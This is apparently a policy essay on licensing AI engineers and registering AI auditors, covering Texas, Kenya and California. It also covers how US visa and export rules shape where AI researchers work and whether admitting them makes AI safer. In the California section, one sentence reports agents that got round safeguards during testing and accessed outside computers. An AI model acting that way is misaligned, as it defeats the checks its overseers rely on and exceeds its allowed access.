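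She also presents Choi as a sceptic who thinks AI too young and unsettled for a professional standard, but his argument in *AI Malpractice* (2024) is rather different. Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, would reserve professional status for occupations that depend on subjective judgement, carry a high risk of bad outcomes and provide an essential service. He accepts that AI is risky, but argues that society does not yet depend on it as it does on ordinary software. He also thinks that deep-learning methods are uniform enough for experts to agree on much of the work. Where experts agree, courts can apply the ordinary test of whether a developer took reasonable care. For the present he favours strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. His point about dependence has surely weakened since 2024, as more people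 have come to rely on AI, but his point about agreement has not.

Sharma has the stronger argument in cases like the COVID tools, because nobody needs a mature science to condemn a model that its developers never tested properly. Customary care tolerates any respectable school of thought, which is how Sharma can have standards in a field full of disagreement. But if experts are divided over whether a new frontier model is safe to release, the engineer who refuses to release it and the engineer who takes her place may both be following the code. The employer can then replace her as easily as before licensing, so the replacement argument is weakest for decisions on which experts disagree.

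### Can an engineer overrule a company?

Mittelstadt supports licensing but doubts that professional ethics can be the main means of governing AI. Large teams from several disciplines build AI systems, often nobody understands the whole system, and investigators can rarely trace a fault to one person. Employers also constrain what developers can do, and he worries that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from unethical business models.

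Sharma uses a hospital to illustrate how licensing would work. The hospital's board sets the budget and its administrators allocate resources, but they cannot impose a cut that would force physicians to commit malpractice. Licensed engineers could similarly reject a deadline that left no time for safety checks.

The comparison with doctors is helpful, but it also supports Mittelstadt. Hospitals are strictly regulated too, so doctors are not patients' only protection. A doctor also has a patient whose interests come first, while an AI developer has no equivalent, and a company's main duty is to its shareholders. Strümke and colleagues agree that governments must regulate the companies too. A licence would be most useful to an engineer who receives a plainly improper order. It would do less to prevent a reckless strategy that a company divides into many tasks, each acceptable under the code.

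### Incumbents and foreign labs

Sharma argues that licensing individual engineers would help new companies compete with large ones. Engineers would keep their licences when they changed jobs, so one could leave a large company, found a rival and show the credential to investors. If the government licensed companies or models instead, she says, talent would gather around the few firms that could obtain approval. Critics might expect personal licences to favour large companies too, since occupational licences usually favour people who already have them.

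That is plausible for engineers who are already qualified. A new company, however, would have to hire licensed staff and insure them, and larger firms could outbid it for a limited supply. The founder of Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to governments, built his product from free code and published papers, and Sharma thinks he had no real talent for AI engineering. A licensing requirement might have stopped him, but it would also stop a self-taught founder with a harmless product. Strümke and colleagues warn that large companies might also "support" professional organisations in order to shape their codes. A board with many lay members offers some protection against this, as would a rule that nobody may practise while serving on the board, which Sharma suggested to Fordham University.

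Her reply to the fear that work will move abroad is less satisfactory. She answers a related complaint, that licensing would chill innovation, by saying that she cares about discovery, which would remain free, and doesn't mind if fewer products reach the market. That doesn't address companies that avoid licensing by moving their training to another country. The government could instead attach the requirement to sales, so that only a licensed engineer, living in any country, could approve a product for American customers. Foreign companies that wanted to sell in America would then have to comply.

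But a rule about sales would not restrict training, and a company with offices in several countries could pass a refused task to a team overseas. Most of the conference authors in the Carnegie count work outside the United States, where an American board would have no authority. Unless other countries adopted a similar code, the chance of replacement would stay close to 90% for any task a company could send abroad.

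## What happened when software and AI practitioners were asked to register?

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, under the same Professional Engineer licence it gives to people who design bridges. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed the idea the following year. It considered licensing "premature" and unlikely to fix the problems of software quality, according to Hadley's *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). Some of ACM's advisers hoped, as Sharma does for AI, that a licence would force a young field to mature, but its council thought the likely harm outweighed that benefit.

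Supporters continued without ACM. NSPE, the Texas engineering board and two bodies from the engineers' institute IEEE developed a software exam with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the national licensing exams. Texas had stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, so until the software exam began in 2013, applicants there had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

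NCEES counted 81 candidates over the software exam's first five annual sittings. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and in February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting. Hadley gives 81 as the exam's total, but that count excludes the last two sittings. Another 19 people had registered for 2018, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

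### Why so few came

Hardly any software engineers needed the licence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on the question, explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company or the federal government. The requirement mainly covers people who offer engineering services directly to the public or sign designs that a state agency must approve. Company teams write most safety-critical software, so virtually everyone who writes it would have been exempt.

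In *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, Laplante (2011), the chair of the exam's development committee, imagined a pizza vending machine that explodes because of a software error and badly burns two people. A vending company had bought the code from a young entrepreneur with no formal education, who wrote it in a basement. The example inadvertently shows a gap in licensing, because under the usual exemption the company could have had its own unlicensed employees write the same code.

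Licensing rates in other branches of engineering fit this explanation. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. State agencies want a licensed engineer's signature on road plans but rarely ask for one on circuit board designs.

Enforcement was also weak. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that it is "tough to get people to take the exam" if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. Hadley adds that few states other than Texas showed much interest, and that even Texas had broad exemptions.

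The few who might have wanted a licence faced a badly designed route to it. Candidates normally first had to pass an eight-hour exam in engineering fundamentals, which covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, subjects that computing students seldom study. They could then need a separate licence in each state where they practised. A licence would also have put them at greater risk from malpractice suits, which courts had been rejecting on the ground that software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson noted that malpractice insurance cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions. Sharma counts this legal exposure as a benefit, but it gives engineers a good reason not to volunteer.

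Two of the task force's other objections would apply equally to an AI exam. After legal challenges from candidates, the examiners had moved to multiple-choice questions, which are a poor way to test judgement about a dangerous system. The examiners also typically took three years to update an exam, so an AI exam written in 2023 could still have been in use in 2026.

Very few programmers get a licence when almost none of them have to hold one. This doesn't show whether a compulsory licence would make software safer, because no state required most programmers to have one. *Get Software Right*, an IEEE-USA InSight opinion piece in favour of licensing, complains, accurately, that the United States all but ignored software licensing and then abandoned it.

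Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, according to *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023). But the rules on who may do the work vary, and the national body for engineering regulators has found them troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. A company can also avoid the reserved title by calling its staff developers.

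### Kenya's bill and its several texts

In Kenya, the proposal came from within the field. Fred Ondieki Sagwe, a representative of the Robotics Society of Kenya, submitted the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill to parliament through a citizen petition in November 2023, according to CoinGeek's *Kenya IT industry rejects robotics and AI bill*. The bill would create a statutory society to set standards, inspect for compliance and enforce a code of conduct.

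Accounts differ on whether Kenya's proposed robotics and AI bill would have required anyone to register. The law firm Clyde & Co wrote in *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024) that organisations that failed to register could face a fine of up to one million shillings (about $6,250), up to two years in prison, or both. TechCabal quoted a licensing clause and an offence clause with the same maximum fine in *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities*. Techpoint Africa replied in *Kenya’s AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* that the bill contained neither the fine nor the prison term.

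A copy of the bill online under the Robotics Society's name, *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), supports Techpoint Africa's account. It offers every Kenyan free individual membership, requires no licence, and sets no penalty for staying unregistered. Its only criminal penalty is for failing to disclose a conflict of interest at a meeting. The copy is dated 4 September 2023 but cites a draft law from 2025, so someone edited it later and it cannot establish what parliament received. A hostile blog post, *The Kenya Robotics and AI Society Bill 2023*, quotes a different penalty clause word for word. Most likely several drafts circulated and at least one contained the penalties.

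The industry objected to more than the penalties. A delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce told a parliamentary committee that nobody had consulted Kenya's AI and robotics communities, and asked parliament to withdraw the bill. AI Kenya, a private initiative that supports data science, called the bill a severe threat to innovation. Elizabeth Mutua, a university lecturer, saw it as a way to create offices and taxes without proper AI legislation. Companies that would have had to pay for licences had an interest in opposing them, but the complaint about drafting is hard to dismiss, since the online copy of the bill also commits the society to promoting school chess clubs, blockchain and a universal basic income.

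Kenya's parliament had passed a similar bill in June 2022 to register and license information technology practitioners. It would have required them to have a degree, shutting out self-taught workers. President Uhuru Kenyatta declined to sign it after complaints from the industry, according to TechCabal. The robotics bill is a draft that has made no headway in the legislative process, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

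Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would reportedly register AI systems instead of people. HapaKenya reports that anyone using AI in critical areas such as health care, education or law enforcement would have to register the system with a new AI commissioner and assess its impact every year. The commissioner would not have to decide who counts as an AI practitioner, and a self-taught programmer could keep working. But the bill provides for fines of up to five million shillings and prison terms of up to two years, and critics again warn that these penalties will deter local startups, while large foreign companies can afford lawyers.

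### Registering the people who check AI

California's registration law applies to a much smaller group, AI auditors. AB 1405 was enacted on 9 September 2026, and its text is reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering with a state agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a lab had done so would probably be covered. A test of a model's dangerous abilities would probably not be covered if it had nothing to do with a state law.

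Applicants list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their standard operating procedure, with trade secrets removed if they wish. They take no exam, so this is in effect a licence that relies on rules of conduct instead of testing competence in advance. Auditors may not review their own work, and a firm may not assign someone to audit a matter for which they had material responsibility at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Anyone may report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from some of these rules.

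Earlier versions of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators weakened this rule, and the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier lab therefore still has a reason to please it.

The cost could also be a problem. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 200 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $25,000 a year. If fees were lower, taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

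Supporters paired the law with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. MLex (2026) links the two bills' success to incidents such as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had got round safeguards during testing and accessed outside computers. Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor that supports both bills, calls the framework voluntary, which is true for AI companies, but auditors must register. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

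NiFhaolain and colleagues had proposed a stronger law in 2023. It would forbid certain AI systems from going ahead until an "AI Architect", a member of a new statutory profession, had signed them off. The architect would check the training data, explain the model's decisions to those affected, carry insurance and answer to a disciplinary body. The architect could be a company employee, so the role resembles Sharma's signing engineer more than California's outside auditor. The plan's most useful feature is that it protects architects from dismissal for carrying out their professional duties, which would make it safer for them to refuse to sign. The employer would still decide which architects to hire and promote.

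### Does licensing raise quality?

Almost a quarter of American jobs require a licence, according to Hadley. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of state borders where licensing rules differed. They found that licensing reduced the supply of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27% on average.

Gains in quality are harder to find. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied an online platform for home services and found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with better customer ratings. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that adopted midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing cut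 maternal deaths by roughly 7%. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) tried to weigh the costs against the benefits. It found that consumers valued licensed work more highly, which made up for about 80% of the higher prices, but that workers and consumers together still lost about 12% of the total value they got from the occupation.

The entry results probably carry over to AI better than the quality results. An exam or a compulsory degree would keep some people out of any occupation, but customer ratings are a poor measure of safety when the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. The midwifery laws set a minimum standard for a trade in which many practitioners had little training and deaths were common enough to measure the laws' effect. The situation with the untested COVID tools was similar. But most engineers at a frontier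 lab would pass a test of minimum competence, and nobody could measure a licence's effect on a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Who has to ask for the licence

Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, argues that a profession needs "demand-side legislation", which reserves certain products or services for licensed people. He considers any progress on licensing software developers "almost inconsequential" without it. This explains the Texas result better than any fault in the exam does, because even a perfect exam would have drawn few candidates when employers could hire people who hadn't taken it.

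Demand can also come from customers. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, reviewed management research and found that voluntary certification can succeed where buyers want it, though compulsory schemes get higher compliance. A hospital might insist on a certified engineer for a diagnostic tool, since it would share the blame if the tool were faulty. A frontier lab's customers have less reason to pay for precautions against the theft of a model or its misuse inside the lab, because most of the harm would fall on other people. For those risks, the state would have to create the demand, either as a large buyer or by passing a law.

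California could create demand for registered auditors with one more statute, which would require each large frontier developer to file a yearly report on its safety framework, signed by such an auditor. As of July 2026, these developers could choose not to hire an auditor.

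## How do visa rules change where AI researchers work?

Few AI engineers have ever needed a professional licence, but every foreign citizen who does AI work in the United States needs an immigration status that permits it. The government therefore already decides which foreign researchers may work there. Most of the immigration rules predate modern AI and rarely mention it. They sort people by nationality, degree, salary and employer.

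### From doctorate to work permit

Lin, an invented researcher, is a Chinese citizen who took her first degree in Beijing and will finish a machine-learning doctorate in Pittsburgh in May 2027. She came on an F-1 student visa. Congress sets no annual limit on these visas, so her main obstacle was security screening. Proclamation 10043, which President Donald Trump signed in 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. It stays in force until a president ends it. The proclamation doesn't name any universities, so consular officers have a lot of discretion. A degree from a university with close ties to the armed forces could have kept Lin out, even if her own work was harmless.

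Policy towards other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 the administration promised to "aggressively revoke" visas, including those of students in critical fields. In August the president said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

Once admitted, Lin could stay for as long as she kept up her studies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to cap stays at four years, after which a student would have to apply for more time. Many doctorates take longer. The National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck the rule down, partly because DHS had not properly considered using its existing student-tracking system instead. Another judge suspended DHS guidance on internships, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Under that guidance, Lin could have used the usual student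 permit for a summer at a frontier lab only if her course required every student to do an internship.

After graduating, Lin can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and for two more years because her degree is in a technical subject. More than 294,250 students took part in OPT in 2024/25, according to Nairametrics' *U.S. proposes $70,000 fee for international student work programme* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later period. The university would have to pay, so Lin's three years would cost it $100,000. Lawsuits from universities or business groups could delay the fee, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes $70,000 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026). If the fee takes effect, it will probably stop more new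 PhDs from working in the US than any other rule described here, because a university gains little from a graduate who leaves to work for a company.

OPT gives Lin time to get an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled jobs. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit or government research bodies are exempt from the cap. Other employers enter a lottery because they want more visas than are available.

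### A lottery that favours high pay

A rule that took effect in February 2026 made a candidate's chances in the H-1B visa lottery depend on the wage offered, which previously had no effect, according to The National Law Review (2026). A job at the lowest of four wage levels gets one entry and a job at the highest gets four, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The levels compare a salary with others in the same occupation and area.

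Four entries give a candidate less than four times the chance that one entry does, because nobody can win twice. In a large pool split evenly among the four levels, with places for 40% of candidates, about 19% of those at the lowest level would win and about 58% of those at the highest. Lin can enter three annual lotteries during her OPT. At those odds, her chance of winning at least one is about 93% if a frontier lab pays her at the highest level, and about 48% if she is paid at the lowest. A start-up that pays partly in shares would probably have more trouble keeping her.

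The first weighted lottery drew 211,600 registrations, down 38.5% from the previous year, according to the human-resources association SHRM. Of the people selected, 71.5% held advanced American degrees, up from 57%, and only 17.7% were at the lowest wage level. USCIS (2026), the agency that runs the lottery, still received enough petitions to fill the cap. The new rules seem to have changed who got the visas much more than how many people got them. These changes can't all be attributed to the weighting, though, because a $100,000 fee was also in force during registration.

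### The $100,000 fee and its successor

Trump imposed the $100,000 fee by proclamation in September 2025, mainly on new H-1B workers who were outside the United States. It did not generally cover people already in the country on student visas, according to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026). Lin would have avoided the fee, unlike a classmate who went home to Beijing before finding an American job.

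A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was an unlawful tax. The appeals court in Boston refused to suspend this decision (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump still extended the order imposing the fee by another year. On 30 September, a judge in California also blocked the agencies from implementing the order until they follow the legal procedure for making rules (The National Law Review, 2026, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*).

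The government was therefore not collecting the fee in October 2026, but it had appealed both rulings. A third appeals court, in Washington, heard a separate challenge in March (Financial Express, *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*, 2026). USCIS says it will collect the fee if the courts allow it, so an employer who hires from abroad still risks having to pay it.

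The White House claims that H-1B registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms fell 92% after the proclamation, and that requests to process visas at consulates fell nearly 97%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). The first figure covers firms that supply contract staff, so it is weak evidence about AI labs. The second could have fallen because employers hired foreign graduates already in America, or because they waited for the courts to rule.

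The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, including one for Lin. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) calculates the fee by dividing about $8.8 billion of immigration costs by 85,000 visas. The department expects employers to keep using every visa, citing a study by the economist George Borjas, who estimated that H-1B workers earn 16.1% less than comparable Americans and that employers would pay a one-time fee of $100,000 to $200,000 to hire them.

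The H-1B fee comes to about $17,000 a year over the six years that the visa normally lasts. That is small compared with a researcher's salary at a frontier lab. But for 76% of the small employers that file H-1B petitions, a single fee would exceed 1% of annual revenue. Universities would be exempt. The fee might therefore move researchers from start-ups to large labs and universities without sending many of them abroad.

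### Staying for good

To keep Lin beyond six years, her employer must make progress towards getting her a green card, which gives permanent residence. The usual first step is a labour certification called PERM, for which the employer must show that no qualified American is available. In October 2026 the administration suspended eight companies from PERM. The Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) lists Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms. Microsoft alone had filed 18,189 applications since October 2019. Its current H-1B staff can keep working, but those near the six-year limit now have a strong reason to move to another employer.

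The same newsletter reports investigations into how nine universities, including Stanford and MIT, use the J-1 exchange visa, which brings many visiting researchers to American laboratories.

A researcher with a strong record can skip PERM by applying as a person of "extraordinary ability", or by persuading officials that her work serves the national interest, but she is still subject to the annual limits on green cards. Congress allots roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and limits people born in any one country to about 7% of them. Applicants born in China or India typically wait for years, even if they have become citizens of another country.

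The O-1 visa lets researchers avoid the H-1B lottery and both H-1B fees. It has no cap, lasts up to three years at first and is renewable. An applicant without a major international prize must usually supply at least three of eight kinds of evidence, including scholarly articles, judging other people's work and high pay. A conference author who reviews papers and has an offer from a frontier lab could plausibly meet three, but an officer must also judge the record as a whole. American restrictions therefore constrain researchers who are already famous much less than someone like Lin, whose best work may be ahead of her.

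### When a conversation counts as an export

Even with a visa that lets her take a job, Lin may not be allowed to see all the technology there. Under the Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through a file, a conversation or a laboratory tour. If sending the technology to China would require a licence, Lin's employer needs a licence before showing it to her. Green-card holders and refugees are exempt.

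The rule affects chip design more than ordinary AI research because the control list covers advanced chips and the tools for making them, but not most machine-learning know-how. Anyone may also share published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Lin's university work therefore probably caused no difficulty, but a chip company would have to check before giving her an unpublished design.

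In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A later government could control weights again, or add certain training methods to the export control list. Labs would then have to obtain licences for some of their own staff or keep them away from the work. This could be very disruptive because many AI researchers in the United States come from China, although some now have green cards or American citizenship.

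### What other countries offer

China opened its K visa to young foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025. Applicants need a technical degree from a recognised institution, or a teaching or research post at one, but they don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The government promised longer stays and easier repeat entry. It said holders could take part in activities such as research exchanges and starting a business, but didn't make clear whether they could take an ordinary job. The visa is too new for the Carnegie count to show whether it attracts AI researchers.

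Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer either. An expert body such as the Royal Society endorses the applicant, who can then stay for up to five years and apply to settle after three or five. Britain sets no cap on these visas but grants only a few thousand a year to main applicants. One deterrent is the cost, which includes a health charge of £1,035 a year for each adult, payable in advance.

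In June 2025 the British government set up a Global Talent Taskforce to attract researchers and entrepreneurs. An accompanying £54 million fund, covering relocation and research costs, was meant to bring in 60 to 80 researchers across all fields, or £675,000 to £900,000 per researcher.

The European Union has mostly offered research money. Its Choose Europe programme, launched in May 2025, promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027. The European Research Council also raised the extra sum that a grant-holder can request for moving to Europe from €1 million to €2 million. Member states still largely control immigration. The EU's Blue Card for skilled workers requires an offer of a job lasting at least six months, with a salary above a national threshold.

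Canada has targeted people with American visas. In July 2023 it offered 10,000 H-1B holders permits to work for almost any Canadian employer, and it received 10,000 applications within two days. People could apply as a backup without moving, so the number of applications is a better measure of interest than of migration. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers.

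These schemes involve far fewer people than OPT. They could still matter for AI, because a few dozen recruits can make up a serious research group, but most of their funding is open to every discipline.

### Do the jobs move abroad?

The H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt companies that depended heavily on the visa much more than others. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, compared the two groups and used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008 as a second test. She found that the restrictions raised employment at American multinationals' foreign affiliates, especially in Canada, India and China. She estimates that a multinational hired roughly four people abroad for every ten visas it failed to get, and that the most international companies hired about nine.

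Frontier labs with research offices in London or Zurich probably resemble the second group. Gulf News reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has moved to expand in India as American rules change. But Glennon counted jobs, and the person hired abroad may not be the one who lost the visa lottery. Lin might go home and join a Chinese lab while her would-be employer hires a local engineer in Toronto.

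Lotteries are useful for research because winners and losers differ only by chance. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Doran, Gelber and Isen matched the lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years to tax and patent records. Winning extra visas led companies to hire fewer other workers and did not detectably increase their patenting. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, by Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, studied the much larger lottery of April 2007 and found that winning let companies grow without replacing many American-born workers. The later result is probably more representative of the programme as a whole, because the earlier lotteries covered only the last petitions to arrive before the cap was full.

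Neither study isolates AI researchers, and Glennon's doesn't either. Most H-1B holders in these samples did more routine technical work than people at a frontier lab do. We therefore can't infer much about a researcher who might have an important idea from the lack of extra patents from an average winner, particularly as many AI labs keep their methods secret or publish them without a patent. The best AI-specific evidence is the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, in which most Chinese researchers at American institutions stayed. It describes what people did under the existing rules, so it can't show what they would have done under different ones.

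Work permit rules also affect who comes to study. In *Quotas and Quality*, Kato and Sparber compared university applicants from countries subject to the lower H-1B cap with applicants from the few countries that have other routes to American jobs. The first group's average test scores fell by about 1.5% relative to the second's. The effect is small, but it suggests that some of the strongest students expected difficulty getting work visas and went elsewhere. A large OPT fee could have a similar effect on future doctoral students.

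### Moving research or reducing it

When a country refuses a researcher a visa, it can lose her work even though most of that work still gets done elsewhere. If a researcher who is refused a US visa is 90% as productive in Beijing as she would have been in Pittsburgh, the United States loses all the work she would have done there, while the world loses only a tenth of it.

*How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, by Kahn and MacGarvie, compared two groups of foreign scientists with American doctorates: those whose Fulbright scholarships required them to leave the United States, and similar scientists who were free to stay. Scientists from poorer countries produced less influential research if they had to leave, while those from rich countries did about as well as the ones who could stay. The effect seems to depend on the quality of the place they go to. China's universities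 and labs have improved so much that if an AI researcher is refused a visa and goes there, their research may now suffer little, unless it depends on computing power that only an American lab can supply.

Restrictions and political pressure can also reduce the output of researchers who stay in a country. *Building a Wall Around Science*, by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, used career and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese scientists with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also fell, by an estimated 2 to 6%. The study covers science and engineering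 broadly, not AI specifically.

### Speed, reversal and selection

An administration can change visa rules within days, though the changes often don't last.

| Change | Start | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | In force two days after the proclamation of 19 September 2025 | Courts have blocked it since June 2026 |
| Weighted H-1B lottery | In force two months after the final rule | In use |
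| Four-year limit on student stays | Final rule in July 2026 | A court stopped it in September and struck it down in November |
| Limit on student internships | Guidance in August 2026 | A court suspended it in November |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposal in August 2026 | No final rule by early October |
| OPT fees | Proposal in October 2026 | Comments closed on 9 November; not in force |
| PERM suspensions | Announcement in October 2026 | Immediate effect on new and pending applications |

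The lottery rule went through the full procedure and was ready for the next round of registrations. Several of the failures were procedural. The California judge objected that agencies had skipped required steps when they imposed the fee, and the internship guidance reversed a practice dating from 1991 without explanation. Export controls are much less likely to fail this way, because Congress has exempted them from most of the usual public comment and court review requirements. If a government wanted to quickly stop foreign staff from learning a particular technique, the deemed-export rule would be a more dependable tool than a visa rule.

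A president can withdraw a proclamation at any time, and agencies can replace their own rules, though that takes longer. Congress sets the H-1B cap and the country limits on green cards. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Mint's *US midterm election 2026 results* (2026) notes that they would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house, to overturn the $100,000 fee by law. Researchers have to plan for longer than any of these decisions can be relied on to last. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not need a work visa until 2033, under a different president.

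No major American visa route selects applicants for their ability to make AI safer. The lottery uses wages as a measure of skill, which favours whatever work the best-paying labs want done. The exemption for universities and non-profit research bodies helps some safety researchers, along with every other kind of researcher there. National-interest green cards offer the best opening for favouring safety work, since officials could decide that testing or controlling AI systems qualifies. Britain could do something similar by choosing experts who understand the field to endorse applicants. Officials in either country would have to judge applicants by their past publications, and those who became permanent residents could immediately move to capability research.

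## Does admitting or refusing foreign AI researchers make AI safer?

People who want the United States to admit more foreign AI researchers mostly argue that doing so would strengthen the country, not that it would make AI safer. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, warns that repelling them would endanger American leadership in AI and, with it, the country's economic and military power. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, wants more green cards, a points system and a government office that scouts for talent. Neufeld (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld*, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that his research was about making the country more competitive.

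The safety argument has come more from online forums. *Strategic High Skill Immigration*, a forum post, holds that skilled immigration can make relations between states more stable and help safeguard the far future. Put together, the case for open admission is roughly this:

1. Researchers speed up AI in the country they join and slow it in the country they leave.
2. The country they join oversees AI better.
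3. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to be careful, while one in a close race can't.
4. Safety researchers achieve more when they can join the teams that build the most capable models.
5. So countries with good oversight should admit as many AI researchers as they can.

On the other side, participants in a forum thread called *Immigration policy that could slow AI* debate ending skilled immigration programmes, or forbidding H-1B holders to work on AI. Other writers object to the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. These worries suggest an opposite argument:

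1. Most AI researchers do capability research, so most visas add to it.
2. A rival that sees a recruiting drive will race harder or retaliate.
3. Some recruits will go home and take know-how with them.
4. Refusing a researcher slows AI overall, because she can't do the same work as well elsewhere.
5. So a country that wants safer AI should admit fewer AI researchers, or at least not recruit them to win a race.

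### Is oversight better where they go?

American regulators have little power to slow a lab down, which is the power that matters most here. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. California's law on safety frameworks lets the companies write their own.

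Since 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, though much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content. It is therefore unclear whether a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco is moving to a country that controls dangerous AI training more tightly. Journalists and outside researchers can, however, criticise labs more freely in the United States.

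Researchers who can't get an American visa may go to Britain instead. Transformer's *How the UK can seize on Trump’s immigration mistakes* argues that Britain could win founders and engineers who would previously have gone to the United States. The British government may be better informed about AI than the American government because it has the AI Security Institute.

### Does a lead buy caution?

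If American labs pulled further ahead of Chinese ones, they would still be competing with each other. Gan models three labs going through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common rule chosen to suit them jointly. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The figures are illustrative, but the same problem applies to any national lead, which gives no single lab room to slow down. A lead therefore adds little safety unless the government uses it to impose a common rule at home, which it could do with less fear of a foreign rival catching up.

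Immigration may also add competitors. Kraus cites research finding that 60% of the American companies on a Forbes list of promising AI start-ups had at least one immigrant co-founder. Most of these companies don't train frontier models, but a few might. In Gan's model, adding labs makes every lab more inclined to race, and total risk rises in the cases he calculates.

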